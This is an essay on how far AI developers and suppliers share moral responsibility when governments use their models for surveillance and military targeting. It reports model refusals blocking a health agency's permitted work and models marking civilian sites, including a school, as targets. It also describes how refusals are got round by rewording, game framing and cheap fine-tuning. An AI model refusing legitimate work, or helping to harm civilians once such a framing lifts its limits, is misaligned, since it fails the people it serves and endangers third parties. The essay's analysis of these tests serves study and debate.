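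The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026 it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. Agencies say these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, not data they buy. In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' records under foreign intelligence law, and EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* describes buying data as a way around that ban.

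Agencies bought such data before language models existed, but they needed analysts to make sense of it. Older tools mostly linked records that shared a name or a phone number. Language models can read posts and transcripts directly, and researchers have used them to match anonymous accounts to named profiles. An analyst can ask a model which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life.

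The Pentagon's chief technology officer replies that law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so suppliers need not add limits. The purchases also have legitimate uses, since they can yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, as The Spokesman-Review notes. A defender could add that it would be odd to bar the government from buying data that advertisers can buy. There is also some oversight. A 2024 framework calls for extra protection of sensitive commercial data and suggests controls such as written justifications and the deletion of Americans' details.

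This is a fair answer to anyone who says the agencies are acting without rules. It is less convincing on whether those rules are enough, because the Pentagon does not count its purchases as mass surveillance. Under the 2024 framework, each agency also decides what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' data and which controls to use. The national security memorandum of June 2026 requires AI use to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how.

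### Who is responsible for many small steps?

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by so little that no victim can feel the difference. Together they cause agony, yet each can say that his own press hurt nobody. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

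Surveillance differs because it may also do good, so a step in it is wrong only if the whole programme does more harm than its purpose can justify. A person who takes such a step is to blame only if they also know about the other steps or have good reason to find out. The app company that sold the nurse's location may not have known that a border agency would use it, and the border officer saw only a flag. The official who combined the data, chose the threshold and decided that a flag would mean questioning knew about all of it. If the programme is unjustified, that official deserves most of the blame, even though no single step broke a rule.

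The model's developer is somewhere in between. It knows that the model can profile a million people, but it may not know that the agency intends to use it that way. If the agency has explained its plan, the developer contributes knowingly. Suppliers have alternatives, since Anthropic refused to allow such use and Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit.

One could object that the government should decide how much privacy to give up for safety, because an elected government has a better claim to make that choice than a software company does. Its claim is stronger here than in the bakery case because many of the people under surveillance can vote, unlike the families near the bakery.

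But voters and courts can correct only what they know about, and the Pentagon has not revealed how much data it buys. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop the government buying sensitive data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. The government has the authority to choose a policy, but it can still be to blame for choosing badly or for letting a programme grow without anyone deciding that it should. Officials and their suppliers would have a much better defence if a legislature had openly approved profiling on this scale after seeing an estimate of how many people would be wrongly flagged.

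An agency could also limit how many people each permission covers. A programme approved for 10,000 profiles a year would have to stop at that number until a named official, who had seen how many earlier flags were false, agreed to more. The nurse might still miss her flight, but there would be a decision she could challenge.

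## Which of a model's built-in values remain after the sale?

The official who chose the threshold in the nurse's case could change it in a minute. It would be much harder to change what the language model treats as suspicious in her posts, because no setting controls that. The developer determined it during training, before the sale, and it affects people like her for as long as the agency uses the model.

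A built-in value here means a choice someone made while building the system about what matters, and how much, that still affects what the system does. Some of these choices are deliberate, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Others are by-products that nobody thought of as moral choices, such as the link in the bakery case between lorries before dawn and weapons. How long a value lasts depends on where in the system it is.

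### Where values enter a system

Suppose the people who label images for a targeting model must mark each blurred lorry as military or civilian, and are instructed to choose "military" when in doubt. A model trained on those labels will also tend to classify blurred lorries as military. The buyer seldom sees the training data or the instructions, and it can't delete the bias afterwards because training spreads the effect of each example across a huge collection of numbers. But the buyer can detect the bias by testing the model on pictures of lorries whose cargo is already known.

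Developers also train a model toward approved behaviour by rewarding some answers over others. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants in a document it calls a constitution, which any buyer can read. The US government has tried to influence this training as a customer, through an executive order directing federal agencies to buy models without built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". A commentary in Defense One (2026) calls that aim impossible but not unreasonable. Its author asked several models more than 80 political questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the closest to neutral, regularly declining to give an opinion. But models are also trained to decline, so the neutral answers still reflected a choice by the developer.

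A model's refusals come from the same training as its other built-in values. The buyer sees a refusal when it happens but may not learn what else the model would refuse. Rewording the request sometimes gets an answer. To remove the refusal altogether, the buyer needs either the developer's help or a model that buyers can retrain.

Thresholds, ranking rules and default settings usually belong to the integrator's product and are much easier to change. A ranking rule might place fixed targets below those that could soon move, or lower a target's rank if there is a clinic nearby. The buyer can insist on seeing such rules before it signs. Default settings, such as whether a rating appears before the photograph, matter because most people don't change them.

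Live filters are separate programs that check, and may block, requests or answers while the model is in use. Whoever runs the service can change a filter overnight without retraining the model, and customers may not notice. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a backlash over a "silent downgrade" in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The company said its restrictions kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips, but it changed course after the complaints.

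The usage policy is the easiest of these for the buyer to inspect, and the buyer can negotiate its terms. The buyer can also break the policy, and the software will work as it did before.

| Where the value enters | Who usually decides | Can the buyer see it? | Can the buyer change or remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Rarely, except through tests | Only by retraining, which may leave some of the effect |
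| Training toward approved behaviour | Developer | Partly, from published principles and tests | Only by retraining |
| Refusals | Developer | When one occurs | Sometimes by rewording, otherwise by retraining or asking the developer |
| Confidence threshold | Integrator or buyer | Yes, if the product displays it | Usually |
| Ranking rules | Integrator | Only if the integrator discloses them | If the product or the contract allows it |
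| Default settings | Integrator | Yes | Usually |
| Live filters | Whoever runs the service | Often not | Only if the buyer runs the service or the supplier agrees |
| Usage policy | Supplier and buyer | Yes | By negotiation |

### The models the Pentagon bought

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made unusually detailed information about one such sale public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled mostly for Anthropic in August, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, live safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov has some of this protection.

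The values a model learned in training last longest. A deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Nobody can update it like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified networks. This protects the Pentagon from interference during an operation, but it also means that if training left a bad tendency in the model, Anthropic can't correct it there.

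Very little remains of the live safeguards after the sale. On commercial Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The scores might help the Pentagon supervise its own staff, provided someone there reads them.

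The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it and can't view the Pentagon's prompts, so if an agency used Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, the company might first learn of it from a journalist.

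Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also complained that the values outlast the sale. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built in through its constitution, and that soldiers could get ineffective weapons and body armour. He is right that training gives a model tendencies the buyer didn't choose. The claim about body armour is speculation, and the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split appeals panel has allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude. If it does, it will get another developer's choices instead.

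A model's built-in values can get in a customer's way after the sale. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which needed the supplier, Anthropic, to remove the refusals. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. A disease agency may have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger, but the court's order doesn't describe the prompts. It also doesn't explain whether the refusals came from the training or a filter, or what Anthropic changed.

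The Pentagon had less of this problem because its models were made for such work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to supply custom models to national security customers. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the example of Claude Gov, which can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". A developer can therefore sell models with different values to different customers, and doing so is a further choice by the developer.

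### What commercial models do when asked for targets

A supplier's rules are a poor guide to what its models will do. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tests of commercial models. In the first, the models had to mark military targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, where civilians, ambulances and medics were also present. In the second, they reported whether people were visible during a long drone survey. When they reported people, simulated strikes followed, and the models then received pictures of the aftermath. The third used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. The photographs were taken before American missiles hit the school in February 2026.

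Vals tested 14 models from eight developers. About half identified targets immediately, and almost all did when told it was for a game (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses to plain requests about drone images, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 36 percent, but in 82 percent when told it was for a game.

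Vals counted a response as marking the school if the model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports the results of 32 trials for each condition. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of plain trials and 72 percent of game trials, a difference of one trial. Three OpenAI models never marked it in the plain trials, but did so in 28 to 41 percent of the game trials. These models may have been no better than Opus 5.5 at recognising a school and simply have refused more often. If so, only their refusals kept the school off the list in the plain trials, and the one false sentence in the game trials was enough to prevent some of those refusals.

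In the survey, Opus 5.5 reported four adults and two small children. The simulation then showed explosives hitting them. Opus 5.5 stopped and wrote that its answers seemed to be "the confirmation step before strikes on people", according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. In one test sequence, it refused about 90 percent of the time, but only about 20 percent when the researchers made the same images look like game graphics.

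No filter blocked any request. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) had cited a new classifier on the company's own platform as the kind of protection needed against surveillance and weapons misuse. Perhaps the classifier didn't cover requests like these, or it recorded them without blocking them. Anthropic called the examples "very clearly" against its rules and said more safeguards were coming. OpenAI also forbids such uses of its public models and is adding safeguards.

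Anthropic objected that the study assesses image recognition, not involvement in any real military operation. Vals tested commercial models, not Claude Gov, and did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in American military workflows. The results therefore can't show how often the Pentagon's software would pick a school. But several models readily did what their developers' usage policies prohibit, so a buyer can't infer a model's trained behaviour from the policy.

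Values can also change between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked targets in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. The researchers link the change in Claude to the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That is possible, but the increase could also come from the newer model reading satellite images better or refusing less in general. Training the same model under both constitutions would be a much better test.

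An upgrade can therefore change a system's values without anyone at the ministry deciding to change them. Developers do publish some warnings. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model had become worse at handling long conversations about tracking and surveillance. Buyers who read this can test for the problem, but they probably won't if they look only at the improved coding scores.

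### How models make military decisions

Drinkall's simulated conflicts come closer to a commander's choices. LLaMA-3.1, Gemini-2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o played countries in crises set in three regions of the world, choosing actions over several turns. Drinkall counted their strikes on civilian objects and scored their tolerance for civilian casualties, based on a figure that military planners use.

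All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 made more of these strikes than Gemini-2.5 and had a higher average casualty score, 28.4 compared with 17.6. Probably nobody at these companies picked those numbers, which presumably result from many decisions about data and training that the companies made for other reasons.

The models' average casualty score also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A ministry that tests a model only with single questions would miss this rise. To detect it, the ministry would have to run whole simulated campaigns, preferably with the instructions and software it intends to use.

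### Can a machine contain a value?

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of values being "in" a model. Langdon Winner defended the idea in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to a biographer, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept out poor and Black people who didn't own cars. The bridges would keep doing this after Moses died. Later scholars doubted the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

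Winner's argument doesn't depend on that example. He also described a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed. It suited large farms, and thousands of small growers and farm workers lost their livelihoods, though nobody had set out to harm them. The lean toward "military" in the lorry labels similarly favours one group's interests over another's, whatever the labellers intended.

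Ibo van de Poel uses a narrower definition in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). A system embodies a value only if its designers meant it to serve that value and using it properly tends to do so. A sea dike, for instance, embodies safety because engineers built it to protect people and it does. Van de Poel distinguishes the embodied value from the one the designers intended and the one realised in actual use. Anthropic intended Claude to stay out of such targeting, but in the Vals results the model marked targets in 71 percent of its responses, so it barely embodied that value. The lean in the lorry labels isn't an embodied value on this definition, because nobody intended it.

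In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), Joseph Pitt argues that only people have values and that artifacts do not contain them in any sense. Nobody can point to a value in a bridge, he argues, only to stone and pavement. Many people with different aims contribute to any large project, so it is also unclear whose values the finished thing would hold.

A language model is a harder case for Pitt than a bridge, because engineers trained it to respond differently to a request for a target and a request for a recipe. He could still reply that this is only a tendency to produce certain outputs, and that the value belongs to the engineers. That seems right, but it doesn't help a supplier avoid responsibility. If the values belong to the people who built the model, they are the people to ask about its tendencies. Whether the values belong to the model or to its engineers therefore matters less for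 responsibility than it seems to, as long as everyone accepts that the tendency persists and that somebody's choices produced it.

### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner gave a reason to treat the choice of a confidence threshold as a moral decision rather than a purely technical one. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more certainty that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

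The same reasoning gives a formula for targeting. Let *p* be the probability that a building is a weapons store, *C* the harm of bombing it if it isn't one, and *M* the harm of sparing it if it is. Bombing has the lower expected harm only if (1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*). If bombing a bakery is nine times as bad as missing a weapons store, the threshold for bombing should be 0.9. An officer who sets it at 0.6 is acting as if bombing a bakery were only one and a half times as bad, even if the officer has never thought about it.

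Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. A developer could likewise argue that its model only gave the bakery a score of 0.87 and that the ministry chose to act on it. Rudner had already answered this by arguing that settling on a probability means accepting that the probability is right.

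A more practical problem is that a trained model's scores can reflect the developer's judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose half of the buildings that look like the bakery really are weapons stores, so an accurate score would be 0.5. If the developer used a standard method to penalise missed weapons stores three times as heavily as false alarms during training, the score would rise to 0.75. A ministry with a threshold of 0.7 would then put every one of these buildings on its list, although half are harmless. The ministry couldn't detect the developer's choice from its own threshold, but it could by checking what share of the buildings scored at 0.75 turned out to be weapons stores.

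Rudner's argument also applies to the usage policy. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic's limits are partly technical, since the company says present technology can't handle some uses safely and reliably. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about the error rate, which is a technical matter. But whether that rate is low enough for a weapon is partly a moral question, because it also depends on the value of the lives at stake.

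### Does a lasting value carry lasting responsibility?

A developer that can't alter a deployed model has no control over it on the day of a strike. Like the drunk driver, it is still responsible if it could have foreseen and prevented the problem earlier. Because it can't make repairs later, it has reason to take more care before release. A company that can fix a fault overnight can reasonably accept more risk at release than one whose model will run unchanged on a classified network.

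A built-in value makes the developer responsible for a harm only if the value contributed to the harm and the developer had a reasonable alternative, such as telling the labellers to mark doubtful lorries as doubtful. If the ministry set the threshold so low that any building with lorries outside would reach the list, the bias in the training data made no difference. If the ministry found the bias in its tests and used the model anyway, it is responsible for that bias too.

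Values meant to protect people can also cause harm. Suppose a model refuses to translate an intercepted message because it describes an attack, and the warning arrives too late. A developer that knew soldiers would use the model for translation would share responsibility for the delay, and if it takes credit for refusals that save lives, it must also accept responsibility for refusals like this one.

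The buyer can change some of the model's built-in values by retraining it. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI retrained for military planning. Such retraining can also remove refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on harmless material also weakened the safeguards, but less. A ministry that retrains a model on its own field manuals could therefore lose a safeguard without intending to.

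If the ministry deliberately removes a refusal and the model then helps to kill civilians in a way the refusal would have prevented, the ministry and whoever did the retraining bear most of the responsibility for the deaths. The developer may keep a smaller share if it released the model in a form that anyone could retrain and had good reason to expect this use. The developer also remains responsible for tendencies that retraining leaves in place, such as associating lorries before dawn with weapons.

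Investigators could often tell these cases apart by giving the bakery file to both versions of the model. If the original gives the building a score of 0.30 and the retrained version gives it 0.87, the retraining introduced the error. If both give it a high score, the error came from the developer and survived retraining. This test works only if somebody has kept the original model and an unaltered copy of the file, which the ministry would have to arrange before the first strike.

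## Does moral responsibility pass to the government when it buys the system?

Suppose the investigators find that the link between lorries and weapons came from the developer's training data. The ministry still accepted the model, chose to use it for targeting and approved the bombing of the bakery. Some people conclude that the ministry alone is responsible for the eleven deaths. TechTarget's *The ethical implications of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon* describes the 2026 contract dispute in similar terms. Anthropic holds that developers keep some responsibility for how customers use their systems, and the Pentagon holds that suppliers should not limit its missions. Anthropic's position is about responsibility and the Pentagon's is about authority, but people on both sides tend to assume that whoever has one has the other.

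### The case for transfer

Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2026) that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint bear the moral and political responsibility for the use of force. They answer to voters, he says, and contractors don't. He notes that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review the target lists. Radar, jet engines and GPS also came without a corporate veto, and nobody expects the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path.

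Leamer is mainly arguing about who should decide, but the reasoning also applies to blame. Blame requires control, and a company would control particular strikes only if it could veto them. It shouldn't have that veto, because nobody elected it and a government whose suppliers could veto its strikes would lose part of its authority over its own armed forces. It therefore seems unfair to blame the company for strikes it had no right to stop.

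The government also knows more about the operation. In the bakery case, the ministry had the photograph of the queue and knew how long its analysts spent on each entry. The developer had neither and probably couldn't have obtained them lawfully. The commander then freely approved the strike, and on Hart and Honoré's account the harm is normally attributed to the person who makes such a choice.

There is also a practical argument for holding only the government responsible. When several parties share the blame, each can point to the others, but a minister who must take it alone has a strong reason to test the software and hire enough reviewers. Companies that expect blame for every strike may also refuse to sell to armed forces, leaving them with worse tools, which can also kill civilians.

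These arguments show that the ministry is responsible, that the company shouldn't choose targets, and that nobody should blame the company for ignoring a photograph it never had. But the company may still be to blame, because it decided whether to sell, which faults to fix and what to tell the ministry. If it hid a test in which the model mistook night deliveries for military traffic, it is to blame for deaths that resulted, even if it had no veto. Voters can punish a minister at an election, but the families near the bakery can't vote in it.

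A supplier's position is similar to a pharmacist's. The doctor has examined the patient and chooses the treatment, so the pharmacist normally relies on the prescription. But a pharmacist who fills a prescription for ten times the safe dose without calling the doctor is to blame if the patient dies, and so is the doctor. A pharmacist who knows that the pills are contaminated can't use the prescription as an excuse. A supplier has good reason to defer to an elected government about which targets to strike, unless it has evidence that the government is choosing them recklessly. But it has no reason to defer about faults in its own product, which it knows better than the government does.

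### Does the buyer's share reduce the supplier's?

Some philosophers reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome, and call it the pie fallacy. Talk of transfer suggests this idea, because it implies that the company loses whatever responsibility for the eleven deaths the ministry takes on. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* illustrates the problem with a killer who recruits a million helpers to each drop one grain of sand into a pit where the victim is trapped. If each person's blame were proportional to the sand they dropped, nobody would have done anything seriously wrong, even though together they buried someone alive.

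The size of each person's contribution might affect their responsibility, but the number of people involved doesn't in itself. If two people separately put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup, each has done as much as a lone poisoner. If each puts in half a lethal dose, each has contributed only part of the cause. That would be equally true if the other half had got into the cup by accident, so each poisoner's share is smaller because of the dose, not because somebody else is guilty.

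The same test works for the bakery. The biased model and the 20-second review caused the deaths together, and either one alone might have been harmless. If a power cut had shortened the review and the ministry had done nothing wrong, the developer's contribution would have been the same. So if the developer's share is small, the ministry's guilt can't be the reason.

Compensation is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. If a court awards the families a million dollars and the ministry pays all of it, the company owes them nothing more. This may be why people expect blame to divide the same way.

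The ministry can still reduce the company's blame by changing what the company knew or could do. If officials promised to test the model on night images and showed the company good results, the company had more reason to think the model was safe. If they lied about those results, the company may not be to blame at all. In both cases the company is less to blame because of what it had reason to believe, so its blame would be the same if the officials had made an honest mistake.

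### What suppliers can foresee

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that those who make AI systems are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended them. They imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who sets it off without ever having heard of it isn't to blame, but someone who throws a rock at another person's head is, even if they refuse to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks think almost every developer of civilian AI can foresee that someone will use it in a conflict.

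Under this standard alone, too many people would be to blame, since a hammer maker can also foresee that somebody will kill with a hammer. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI differs from earlier technology because it can strengthen so many other technologies at once. That makes greater harm possible, but a more convincing difference is that a hammer maker can do little about murders except stop making hammers, while an AI developer has several other options.

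They propose three measures that they think can reduce or even remove a developer's responsibility. A developer could compare how well students and experienced commanders plan an operation with the model's help, to learn how much the model adds to their abilities. It could hide a mark in the model's numerical weights, so that investigators who get hold of a copy can trace it. It could also monitor how the model is used and report signs of conflict. These measures help a company with a defence contract less than one worried about strangers misusing its model. Testing is the most useful of the three under a defence contract, because the ministry already knows whose model it bought, and the developer can't monitor a classified network it has no access to.

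Trusilo and Danks leave out companies that build systems specifically for security work. Those companies have even less excuse, because a military customer is paying them for a use that other companies only foresee. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was reportedly worth about $200 million. A company that earns that much can't easily claim that it had no choice or couldn't afford more tests. Profit itself doesn't cause deaths, though, and a company that gave its model away would be just as much to blame for hiding a fault.

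Suppliers also know about faults that buyers can't see, although Wood and Rebera point out that developers may be as unable as users to trace how a large model gets from input to output. The developer still has the training data, its own test results and complaints from other customers. If three customers have separately reported that the model misreads night images, only the developer may know about all three reports.

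### When helping becomes complicity

A supplier may be responsible for more than its own faults, such as a hidden defect. If its software works perfectly but a government uses it to do wrong, the supplier may be complicit, meaning responsible for contributing to someone else's wrong.

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* sets out the problem that the philosopher's book *Complicity* addresses. People usually assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. On those assumptions, nobody in the crews of the hundreds of bombers that attacked Dresden in February 1945 would be accountable for the fire, because each crew could have said that the city would have burned without its bombs.

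Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it. Each crew meant to do its part in bombing the city, which is enough to make it accountable. Similarly, an engineer who tunes a ranking so that an air force can strike more targets intends to do her part in its campaign. If the campaign is wrong, she can't excuse herself by showing that her change didn't affect the bakery's place on the list.

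This principle fits a supplier that joins a military project better than one that sells the same model to hospitals, schools and a ministry, because a sale alone doesn't show that the supplier intends to take part in what the customer does. The principle may also hold too many people responsible. A cleaner at the engineer's company who is proud of its defence work is also doing her part, but it would be absurd to blame her much for the bakery. Distinguishing her blame from the engineer's requires some measure of how much each contributed.

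Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it. Complicity is a lesser involvement and comes in degrees.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists the factors that determine the degree. Some concern the contribution: how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether the contributor could undo it, and whether the contributor helped to make the plan or only followed it. Others concern the person, who may or may not have acted voluntarily, known about the contribution and known that the act was wrong. The contributor may also have shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The book combines these in a formula:

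*blame* = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Here *R* stands for how voluntarily and knowingly the contributor acted, *B* for how bad the main wrong was, *C* for the contribution and *S* for shared purpose. If *R* is zero, as it is for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, the contributor bears no blame. A contributor can still bear a lot of blame when *S* is zero, so a supplier may be to blame even if it regrets every civilian death.

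Nobody can measure these quantities, but because the formula multiplies them, smaller differences in knowledge and involvement can combine into a large difference in blame. If *B* is 100 and *S* is zero, a contributor with an *R* of 0.3 and a *C* of 0.1 gets 3 units of blame, while one with twice the *R* and five times the *C* gets 30. The formula also has no term for how much blame anyone else deserves, which fits the argument against treating blame as a pie.

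A developer can be complicit only in a wrong that somebody else commits, so a theory of complicity is useful only where the buyer is at fault. If the ministry reviewed the bakery carefully and a hidden fault in the model misled it, the ministry may have done nothing wrong. In that case, the developer is the main wrongdoer rather than complicit in someone else's wrong.

### Three suppliers

In the exercises described earlier, one-minute reviews let through 70 more wrong targets per 1,000 nominations than ten-minute reviews. If the ministry still keeps the one-minute review because it wants more strikes, even for buildings that it could safely wait until next week to strike, it commits a serious wrong to which three suppliers have contributed.

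The first company, a developer, sells a general language model on standard terms, and the ministry uses it to summarise intercepted messages. EleutherAI's case was similar. This research group released a language model for anyone to use, and according to Trusilo and Danks, Palantir adapted it for a demonstration of a battlefield assistant, and there is no evidence that EleutherAI built it for conflict. Such a developer's contribution is remote and fairly easy to replace, and it doesn't know how long the reviews take, so it deserves little or no blame for the ministry's policy. It would deserve more if it learned about the policy and then offered the ministry a faster version.

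An integrator that tailors a targeting product for the ministry is much closer to the harm. It designs the ranking that puts the bakery near the top and the screen where the analyst sees it. If the ministry's specification calls for one decision a minute, the integrator knows the pace and should at least ask what the exercises showed. It is following a plan the ministry made, which counts in its favour. But it could have built the screen to show the latest photograph first, and it could still make that change before the next strike.

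The third company also keeps its own staff at the headquarters. Every morning they adjust the threshold, clear technical faults and help the officers get through the list. They have seen the results of the exercises. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime so that it can track innocent people. By contrast, a researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm only contributes to later harm and may not be to blame at all.

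The wrong here is accepting those 70 avoidable mistakes for the sake of speed. Staff at headquarters who know that figure and raise the number of nominations each morning are carrying out that policy, so they are probably co-principals. They share the ministry's lawful aim of winning the war, not a plan to kill civilians, which is a fair reason not to treat them like the regime's consultants, but they still take part in accepting the mistakes. If they had protested and refused to lower the threshold further, they would be contributors at most.

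Individual engineers are responsible as well as their companies. *Applying the rules of just war theory to engineers* (2006) argues that engineers in the arms industry are responsible for which company they work for and what kinds of weapons they develop, even though they are outside the chain of command. An engineer who would lose her job by refusing the work has some excuse, but it is a weak one if other companies would hire her within a month.

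### Are AI suppliers like arms makers?

Leamer's examples assume that nobody blames arms makers, which is only partly true. According to E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*, scholars have mostly studied states as regulators of the arms trade, but campaigners have criticised companies for generations. *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?* (2007) says that research on corporate responsibility has ignored the arms industry, largely because people associate the industry with national sovereignty. If so, the lack of blame may reflect a habit of looking only at governments, and it would be circular to use that habit as evidence that only governments are responsible.

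Weapons designers sometimes blame themselves. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, said in 2006 that he was distressed when people used it to kill peaceful civilians, but calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country. Forge replies in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that knowingly providing the means to harm people is wrong unless the harm is justified. A design also outlasts the emergency that justified it. A trained model is more like the rifle's design than a single rifle, because anyone who has the numbers that make up the model can copy them.

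Forge proposes that designers work on weapons only when their country faces an immediate threat, and license their designs only until the threat has passed. He expects people to call this utopian. It would also leave a country badly prepared, because systems such as radar take too long to develop once an invasion is imminent. But a licence that limits what the customer may do resembles the usage policies AI companies write now.

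Even so, few people would blame Ford for a particular raid. AI suppliers differ from Ford in several ways, though not all of these differences make them more responsible.

**Updates after the sale.** A company that runs its model as an online service still has some control over it on the day of the strike. A developer whose model sits unchanged on a classified network is closer to the position of Ford, which couldn't redesign a bomber that was already over Germany. Updates also weaken the argument that acceptance relieves the supplier of responsibility, because the ministry accepted a particular version. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anybody has fully reviewed the old one. If the company replaces the version that the ministry tested in March, those tests are little evidence of how the new version will perform in a strike in June.

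**Opacity.** Air force engineers could take a B-24 apart and see why a bomb door stuck. They can't do this with a large model, so the ministry accepts it without understanding it. The company doesn't fully understand the model either, but it knows this and chooses to risk selling a product for lethal use when it can't predict the product's mistakes. The ministry also takes a risk, and Wood and Rebera warn that using such a system can be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous.

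**General-purpose** design partly favours the AI developer. Ford knew what its bombers were for, while the developer of a general model may have had spreadsheets and school essays in mind, so the developer is less involved in any particular military use than Ford was. But a general model may reach a targeting office without anyone having tested it on targets, whereas a bomber maker tests its product for bombing. A developer that knows a ministry is using its model for targeting has to carry out those tests or tell the ministry that it hasn't.

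A supplier whose staff adjust thresholds at headquarters has gone well beyond building a tool, whereas Ford's workers did not fly with the crews and pick out factories to bomb. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as the 18th Airborne Corps's work with developers to improve its software. This cooperation makes the software safer, but the developers also learn how the corps uses it and can't later claim they didn't know.

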